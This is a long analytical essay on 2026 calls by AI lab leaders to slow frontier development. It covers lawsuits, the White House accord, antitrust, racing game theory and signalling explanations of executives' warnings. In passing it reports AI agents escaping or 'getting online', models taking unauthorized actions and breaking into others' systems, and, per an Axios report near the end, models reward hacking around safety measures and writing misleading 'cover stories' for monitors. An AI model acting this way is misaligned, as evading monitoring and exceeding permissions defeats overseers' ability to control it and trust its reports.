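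This kind of law also suits broken safety promises better than securities law does, because the attorney general mainly has to show that the public was likely to be deceived and does not have to find an investor who lost money. General enthusiasm about safety probably still wouldn't lead to liability, but a specific claim about monitoring might.

In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Altman, over harm the state blames on ChatGPT. The claims include deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the complaint, the attorney general asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for what he did as head of the company. The case concerns a product on sale, not the pace of research. If it succeeds, though,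 executives will have their lawyers read their essays more carefully, and the public may get fewer clear promises.

### The White House Accord

At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) named Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) as the companies at the meeting. Microsoft is not on the list. Nvidia mainly sells the chips the others use.

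The signatories agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic cited the pledge to work with independent evaluators when it admitted METR two weeks later. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. A company could also honor all of these terms without delaying anything.

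It could become enforceable in two ways. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation. Even without regulation, a company that advertised its compliance and then skipped the audits might be guilty of deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission has brought deception cases against technology companies before. In 2014 it brought one against Snapchat for telling users that their messages disappeared when there were easy ways to save them. The settlement put the company's privacy program under outside monitoring for 20 years.

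### What Amodei and OpenAI ask legislators for

Amodei's November proposals would fill most of the gaps in the table. Labs would have to accept embedded evaluators and could no longer send them away. The government could block training and internal deployment as well as release, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act allows. He has not yet attached these proposals to a bill. Mowshowitz listed the bills Amodei did endorse by name as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They are meant to restrain China by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would hardly restrict Anthropic.

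He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side with a deterrent.

OpenAI's requests have changed more. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI and be able to revoke licenses, which would have included a power to block models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards and added that OpenAI need not wait for legislation to act. In November he and Brockman called for limits on capability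 without saying who would enforce them. Amodei has made a definite request about the power to stop a model, while Altman's request was more definite in 2023 than it is now.

The two companies have also differed over whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntarily cooperating with the federal government. That year Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to block state AI laws without a federal replacement, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Brockman, though not OpenAI itself, has since helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national standard, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. These donations are better evidence of what Brockman and Anthropic want than most of their essays. But Anthropic's donation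 conflicts with its leaked draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

States have passed the only American laws written for frontier labs, and a state brought the suit over the Hugging Face attack. If Congress overrode those laws before settling on thresholds, the labs would have fewer outside limits in the meantime than they do now. Supporters of preemption have a fair point that a model is the same in every state, and that 50 sets of rules could require a lot of compliance work without making it safer. Mowshowitz would accept federal control over matters such as deepfakes and content labels but wants states to stay free to regulate frontier models.

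How much survived would depend on a bill's wording. A bill that overrode state laws "on AI development" would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but might not affect Bonta's suit, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in California. A bill that made compliance with federal standards a complete defense could also end suits like his. Amodei opposes that kind of defense, so readers can check whether any bill Anthropic supports includes one.

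## Testing the claim that no company can slow down alone

No American law yet limits how fast a lab may train its models, so the labs' own reasons for not going slower matter greatly. Their leaders usually argue that a company that slows down alone falls behind and changes nothing. Kaplan used this argument to explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and it is also why most of Amodei's plan depends on other companies and governments. The strength of the argument depends on how long the delay is and which lab is delaying.

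### The argument, one premise at a time

1. If one lab slows down, its rivals will continue at full speed.
2. The leading labs are so close together that the slower lab will soon fall behind.
3. A lab that falls behind loses customers, investors and researchers. It then has less influence over safety standards and can no longer study the most capable models.
4. Dangerous abilities will arrive at about the same time anyway, perhaps from a less careful lab.

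If all four are true, a lab that slows down alone pays a high price for nothing.

The fourth premise is much weaker for a lab in the lead. Suppose lab A would reach some dangerous ability on June 1 and lab B on September 1. If B takes six extra weeks, the ability still arrives on June 1, but if A does, it arrives in mid-July. A can keep postponing it until September 1, when B gets there. A leader acting alone can therefore delay the frontier by as much as its lead, while a follower cannot delay it at all. Anthropic was at or near the front for much of 2026, so it is less justified in relying on this premise than most of its competitors are.

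Amodei's November essay gives a reason to doubt part of the third premise. He wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies become interested in the practice "almost without fail". If he is right, restraint can attract researchers. Racing may also drive some away. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. But one resignation and a chief executive's recollections are weak evidence, and investors may care less about caution than researchers do.

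### What 1,171 employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter signed by AI company employees, also says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signers included several people who run research at the competing labs: Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, including Kaplan and Jack Clark, also signed.

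The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They also did not propose a speed limit or a deadline, or ask their own employers to do anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter, which was easy because it required nothing of them. The CBS News headline, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, overstates the letter's request.

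Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that slowing down would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He said he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Whether common knowledge is enough to change what a lab does depends on what the lab would gain by racing.

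### Two labs and two kinds of race

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two labs each choose to slow down or race, and a higher number means a better result for that lab.

| A lab's choice | Its result if the rival slows | Its result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning is very valuable | 5 | 2 |
| Race, when winning is less valuable | 3 | 2 |

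Both labs do better if both slow down (4 each) than if both race (2 each). A lab does worst if it slows down alone.

When winning is very valuable, a lab that expects its rival to slow down will race, because it gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. A lab that expects its rival to race will also race, because it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both labs therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking doesn't solve it, because each lab would break an agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

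A penalty can solve this problem. If a regulator takes 1.5 points from any lab that races, racing yields 3.5 points against a slow rival and 0.5 against a fast one. Slowing down still yields 4 and 1, so it is now better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 point has this effect, because without one, racing yields exactly 1 point more than slowing down in both cases.

When winning is less valuable, a lab that is sure its rival will slow down will do the same, because it gets 4 points for slowing down and only 3 for racing. It races only if it fears that its rival will. With these numbers, a lab should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 50 percent. Economists call this an assurance game, and here common knowledge and outside evaluators could be enough without any penalty for racing. A penalty of half a point would still help, by lowering the threshold to 25 percent.

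Leaders who argue that no company can slow down alone usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, but their warnings fit an assurance game better, because winning is worth less if the winner may lose control of what it has built. A chief executive who believes this risk is serious should be willing to slow down once the others credibly promise to do the same. The exception is a leader who thinks any rival would be much more dangerous in the lead, since that belief makes winning more valuable and slowing down alone worse.

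The example has only two labs, but Anthropic alone has at least five large American rivals (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft). If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping to a slowdown, the chance that all five will is 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it falls to 33 percent. If one holdout is enough to spoil the result, a lab could trust each of its rivals fairly well and still decide to race.

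It also treats the race as a single choice, whereas labs choose again with each new model. A lab that sees a rival cheat can speed up in the next round, which gives the rival a reason not to cheat. But this works only if labs can find out what the others are training, and at present they mostly cannot.

### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

The delays of 2026 partly test the second premise, that a lab which slows down will soon fall behind. OpenAI paused some of its training twice and held back its largest run until the end of August, yet it released Astra in early September. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public for nine weeks, and the model it then released led the major benchmarks. Neither company lost its place at the frontier. Postponing its share offering may have hurt OpenAI more, though companies postpone share offerings for many reasons. The effect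 of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is not yet known, since the delay runs until January.

So a leading lab can survive delaying some of its work for a few weeks. But other research continued in every case, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would set back dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These delays don't show that a lab could survive losing three months of progress.

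Anthropic's long delay in releasing the first Claude supports the leaders' claim better, because ChatGPT got most of the attention in the meantime. But Anthropic had recovered enough by 2026 to compete for first place.

Rivals copied one another's measures that make a company easier to check. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to accept outside evaluators, though Amodei has pointed out that the White House Accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining figures less than two weeks after Pachocki published OpenAI's.

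The pauses themselves did not spread in the same way. Anthropic paused some training within weeks of OpenAI's first pause, but it did so because its own models had taken unauthorized actions. OpenAI's second pause came soon after Amodei's essay, but OpenAI ordered it because another agent had got online. In both cases, the company would probably have paused even if its rival had not.

### Google DeepMind, SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft

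The heads of other labs have also supported a slowdown, mostly in a sentence or two. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "urgent action" in the time left before AI matches people's general abilities, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. In September he wrote that Amodei's plan needed refining but that its "direction is correct", as reported in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He was giving an opinion on someone else's proposal, but Google DeepMind did take part in talks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that month that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

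Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI lab xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Musk has the longest record of the four because he also signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and every key company to join it, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies would not agree. No leading lab announced such a pause.

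Musk had registered xAI earlier that month. He presented it to the public in July 2023, and in November it released its first model, Grok. This did not break the letter's terms, though it looks hypocritical. The letter asked labs to stop only above the level of GPT-4, and the first Grok was weaker than that. The pause would therefore have held back OpenAI while leaving a new competitor free to catch up. Musk had been warning about AI for years and may have been sincerely worried, but his signature is poor evidence of it because the pause would have helped his own company. His later actions are more informative. In 2024 xAI built a data center in Memphis with 100,000 specialized chips and used it to train models meant to beat everyone else's.

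Meta's record is mixed. Zhao, its chief scientist for AI, wrote under the July letter that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". At the White House in September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke about several layers of auditing and controls and the need for public confidence in the technology, Open Magazine reported. Meta signed the accord, which has no legal force, after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, which is tied to a law.

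Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from trying to build human-level AI independently. In November Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. In December he said that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape the company's control. Like Amodei's "we would stop", this promise is conditional, and neither man specified who would decide that the condition had been met.

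The best-documented training delays of 2026 were all at OpenAI and Anthropic. The other four companies may also have delayed training, since labs can postpone a run without telling anyone. But a secret delay cannot reassure rivals, so it does not help end a race.

### Competition law

Two labs that wanted to slow down together would face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition, and competition to build better models is the kind it protects. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. AI labs would have a better motive, but courts do not readily accept a good motive as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive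 bidding was justified because it kept buildings safe.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the leaders' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages. The alleged harm is to people who pay for AI subscriptions (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

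The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because rivals do not break the law by separately deciding to do the same thing. They would probably also have to show that the labs actually slowed down. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs could demand training schedules and internal messages, which outsiders need to judge whether the delays were real. The labs could argue in court that they slowed down less than their leaders' essays suggested.

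Legal risk can also make a race harder to stop. In the assurance game above, both labs get 4 if they slow down together. If each expects lawsuits over their agreement to lower that payoff by more than 1, it falls below 3, and racing becomes the better choice even against a rival that is sure to slow down. Even the simplest form of assurance, a public offer such as "we will wait 60 days before using a new model if our rivals do the same", carries legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes treated an invitation to restrict competition as illegal even when nobody accepted it.

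The government has shown little interest in a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He thought regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which goes beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of corporate power, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

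Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would let labs share information about threats. That permission would not let them agree to limit the pace of development.

Antitrust specialists mostly think an exemption is unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would give the labs some reassurance but would not bind private plaintiffs like the four consumers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the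 lawyer Evan Miller, also argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

Competition law is therefore a good reason for the labs not to sign a private pact, but it does not stop any of them from slowing down alone or from jointly asking Congress to limit the pace of development. The law generally protects joint lobbying, and a lab that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals. The bigger obstacle to such a statute is political. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms of his accord with the labs as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

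### The argument from China

Even if every American lab slowed down, Chinese labs might not. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a general pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. He fears that if American labs waited longer than that, the Chinese government could gain control of the most powerful AI, and he considers that outcome worse than the risk of continuing carefully.

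This is an argument against a long pause by the whole country, but it doesn't show that American labs need to race one another. If the lead over China is nine months, a law could slow every American lab by three months and leave the country six months ahead. Amodei accepts this reasoning. According to ABC News, he wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He also wants strict controls on chip exports, which would lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety work.

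Chinese labs may also depend on American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American models. If they are right, Chinese labs would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would matter less as Chinese research improved.

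Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree with Amodei more deeply. They want a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so they think the United States will probably need an agreement with China in any case. Lifland argues that pausing first would gain time and show the Chinese government that the United States is serious about negotiating. He would have American labs resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

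The case for stopping first is that Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American proposal for restraint while American labs are accelerating, and a pause would be hard to fake. But a pause could use up the American lead during the talks. If China continued at full speed, a nine-month lead would shrink to six months after three months of fruitless negotiation and disappear after nine. China could also prolong the talks deliberately. Lifland's plan would need a deadline and a way to tell honest bargaining from delay.

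There are less drastic ways to begin. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good first step, before any international deal. A law that slowed all American labs would give negotiators an example to cite, and it would not require China's permission. The two governments have also started to talk. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each side find out about accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, although it does not slow anyone down.

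A single lab can do little about China directly, because it cannot negotiate for the United States or stop its competitors from catching up. But it can support a law that would slow all American labs at once. Such a law would protect the lab from domestic rivals and still leave most of the lead over China.

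## Weighing the explanations for why leaders warn about their own products

Leaders who ask for a law to slow every lab may be afraid of AI, but they may also expect the law to hurt their competitors or hope that the request will make their own models sound powerful. A leader can have several of these motives at once, even for a single statement. Angelo (2026) recalled in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* that Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Employers could take that warning as a description of the product, even if office workers took it as a threat.

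### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is sincere fear. Neither Amodei nor Altman had a chatbot to sell when he took up the risks of AI. Amodei wrote that he began working on them in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a February 2015 blog post, months before he helped found OpenAI.

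A less flattering explanation is that warnings advertise the product. Its best-known proponent is Altman himself. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he was discussing Anthropic's Mythos Preview when he said it was "incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb and then offer chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. He thought fear was also an effective way to argue that only one trustworthy company should control AI. But he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, and by November he was issuing similar warnings.

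David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks was claiming that Anthropic frightens officials into writing strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in the company.

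Leaders may also be protecting their companies from lawsuits and public anger. If something goes badly wrong, an executive who has spent years asking for regulation can say that legislators knew about the danger and did nothing.

The last explanation is that leaders warn to keep worried staff from leaving. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, many are frightened, and any of them can quit. Amodei's account of recruiting supports this, since he says many people chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice.

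### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when a listener should believe someone who has a reason to mislead. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by saying it when it is false or by not acting on it. A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that statements can be informative even when they can't be checked and lying carries no penalty, but that they become less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. Suppose a chief executive knows how dangerous her new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger justifies, but the executive wants them 10 points stricter because strict rules hurt smaller rivals. If the regulator believed exact numbers,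 the executive would report 50 when the truth was 40, so the regulator can't trust them.

The leader can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. If she says "below", the regulator assumes the middle of that range and sets the rules at 15; if she says "above", it sets them at 65. When the danger is exactly 30, she wants rules at 40, halfway between the two. At any lower danger she prefers 15, and at any higher danger she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. But if she wanted rules 25 points stricter than the danger warranted, she would always claim the higher level, and the regulator would learn nothing. A vague warning such as "AI is moving too fast" may therefore be the most that a leader with a stake in the answer can credibly convey.

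Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an act can be convincing evidence of a quality only if it is easier for people who have that quality. In his example, if able workers find a degree easier to earn than other workers do, the degree can show employers who is able, even if it teaches nothing useful.

Now suppose the same chief executive can delay her model, at a cost of $150 million in lost sales. If she thinks the model is dangerous, she expects the delay to prevent accidents that would have cost the company $80 million, so the net cost is $70 million. If she isn't worried, the net cost is the full $150 million. Suppose also that a reputation for caution is worth $100 million in customers and recruits. She will then delay only if she is worried, so outsiders can treat a delay as evidence that she is. If the reputation is worth $200 million, she will delay in either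 case, so even if her worry is sincere, the delay is not evidence of it.

### What each explanation predicts

| Main motive | What outsiders should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Leaders sound at least as worried in private, and accept losses that bring no publicity | Private calm |
| Advertising | Public claims of danger go beyond private ones, and come before launches and fundraising | Warnings that make the product look unreliable |
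| Burdening smaller rivals | Companies lobby for rules that are hardest on newcomers | Lobbying for rules that are hardest on the leaders |
| Protection from lawsuits and anger | Companies seek legal shields and play down their own incidents | Opposition to a legal shield |
| Keeping staff | Warnings follow resignations, and come with changes that employees can see | Warnings that ignore what employees are asking for |

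In 2026, the incidents and the fundraising came too close together for timing to show whether fear or advertising prompted a warning. Amodei published his September essay two months after the attack on Hugging Face, four days after one Anthropic researcher announced his resignation, and one day after a former colleague explained his own. Anthropic sold shares to the public about ten weeks later. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) mentioned the resignations and the planned share sales, and noted that critics had dismissed earlier warnings as attempts to build excitement about AI. The essay's date fits fear, advertising and an effort to reassure staff about equally well.

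The warnings of November 30 are harder to explain as fundraising, because Anthropic had already collected its money and OpenAI had put off its own share offering. But a company still has reason to advertise after it lists, since its founders and employees own shares and a high share price makes it cheaper to raise more money later.

The content of the warnings is more useful than their dates for weighing these explanations. Altman's bomb comparison fits the announcement of Mythos Preview, which emphasized the model's ability to find software flaws. It fits Amodei's September essay less well. His main example was an accident at a competitor, but he added that similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. A company that wants to sell agents to banks and hospitals gains little by telling them that its agents sometimes break into other people's systems.

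### What the companies lobby for

In August 2026, Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has favored exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Sacks then objected that a regulatory agency for AI would create long queues of models waiting for approval.

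The laws support Amodei's claim about smaller companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, is strictest for the largest ones. A queue for approval would also be hardest on the labs that release frontier models most often, including Anthropic. A speed limit would be even worse for the leader, because followers can catch up while the leader waits. Two other points fit Sacks's explanation better. A newcomer that reached the frontier would have to satisfy every rule at once, with fewer lawyers than Anthropic has. And the bills that Amodei endorsed by name in November would mostly restrict Chinese competitors.

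Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face more rules than AI labs do. That is a good answer to the claim that safety rules destroy competition. It isn't evidence of why Anthropic wants those rules, since a company can support a good law for selfish reasons.

The two companies differ more clearly in their lobbying over liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's support fits a desire for protection from lawsuits, while Anthropic's opposition does not. Amodei took the same side in November, when he argued that obeying a federal law should not protect labs from lawsuits over carelessness.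 Anthropic's record is less consistent, however, because the draft bill that leaked from the company in October would have overridden parts of state AI law.

Warnings seem to be a poor way to calm the public. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked leaders in April to tone down their rhetoric, while people in the industry were facing personal attacks, according to Angelo. Anthropic's warnings didn't satisfy people who share its fears either. Shortly before the company's listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, Nolan reported.

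Baker thinks Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and fed opposition to new data centers. Amodei answered that people distrust AI companies mainly because the companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic's business, which makes it more likely that Amodei is sincere. They are weaker evidence of his sincerity if they do the business little harm, as Amodei's answer implies.

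### What they say in private and in legal documents

In the few comparisons available, AI companies seem to have disclosed more worrying information privately than publicly. Anthropic's confidential report allowed for a larger speedup of its research than its public one did, and California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about far more escapes by its agents than the public had heard of. Leaders who were inventing dangers to advertise their models would be expected to sound calmer in private. Leaders warn the public about AI in general, but their companies may say too little about their own problems. A company worried about lawsuits or public anger would behave this way, and so might one whose leaders also feared AI.

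Older private evidence suggests that the worry was real. In a 2015 email to Musk, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. In sworn Senate testimony in May 2023, he said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Both statements match what he was saying in public. The email also shows that Altman's worry was a reason for him to enter the race.

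Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. That would suggest Amodei was thinking more about dominance than danger. But Baker's account is secondhand, and Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence because false statements in it could expose the company to lawsuits from investors. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. If this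 is the delay that Amodei announced on November 30, the prospectus and the essay agree on what Anthropic postponed and on one of the two main reasons. Only the essay is known to have given the other reason, alignment. A lab that had made up a delay for publicity would have been reckless to include it in a prospectus. Anthropic's lawyers could still have approved the disclosure if pretraining was likely to be delayed for ordinary reasons too.

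### The September resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. According to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Skeptics have long suspected that such warnings are meant to make AI seem all-powerful, but Coxon insisted that his was not a "marketing stunt".

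Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than his denial. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his equity was due to vest. On that schedule, he would have received it in early November, just before the company's record share sale. Someone who wanted only to promote AI, or to get rich from it, would have waited. His resignation therefore comes close to Spence's costly signal, although he also gained a large audience.

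Coxon's sincerity does not establish Amodei's, but it does show that at least one person with access to frontier research was afraid enough to accept a personal loss. He also had support inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger still worked there, so his reply was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares while presenting itself as a safety-minded lab.

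Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, published his explanation three days after Coxon. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race. The researchers can stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. A chief executive's promise to slow down gives people in that position a reason to stay.

### What employees told Axios in November

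On November 24, 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

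The sources said that more capable models are better at reward hacking, sometimes by getting around safety measures, and show less of their reasoning. They said some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This is worse than what Pachocki had described in public two months earlier.

Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders only products built with them. That would protect the public from misuse, but the labs could still use the models to build stronger ones. It would also leave a few companies in sole control of the best AI, which is what Altman had accused Anthropic of wanting.

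An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson disputed that staff were worried or named a test that would stop training.

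The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how many of several thousand employees agree with them. Employees who wanted to promote their company would hardly propose that it stop training models, even though they often own shares and "too powerful to release" is a flattering thing to say about a product. The report is therefore good evidence that the fear inside the labs is real, but weaker evidence about the people in charge. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

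It also gives some support to the idea that leaders warn to keep their staff. Amodei published his second essay six days later, and the changes it described included moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, which employees could see for themselves. The pretraining delay can't have been a reaction to the Axios report, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentions the delay in that report.

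### Anthropic's share price on the day of the delay

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the share price jumped. Cynics could take the jump as proof that the warning was an advertisement, and supporters as proof that investors reward caution.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.86 percent higher at $106.45, adding $190 billion to the company's value, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report. To find out how much an announcement moved a share, economists first subtract the movement they would have expected without it. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent that day, so if Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the index, about 14 percentage points would be left to explain.

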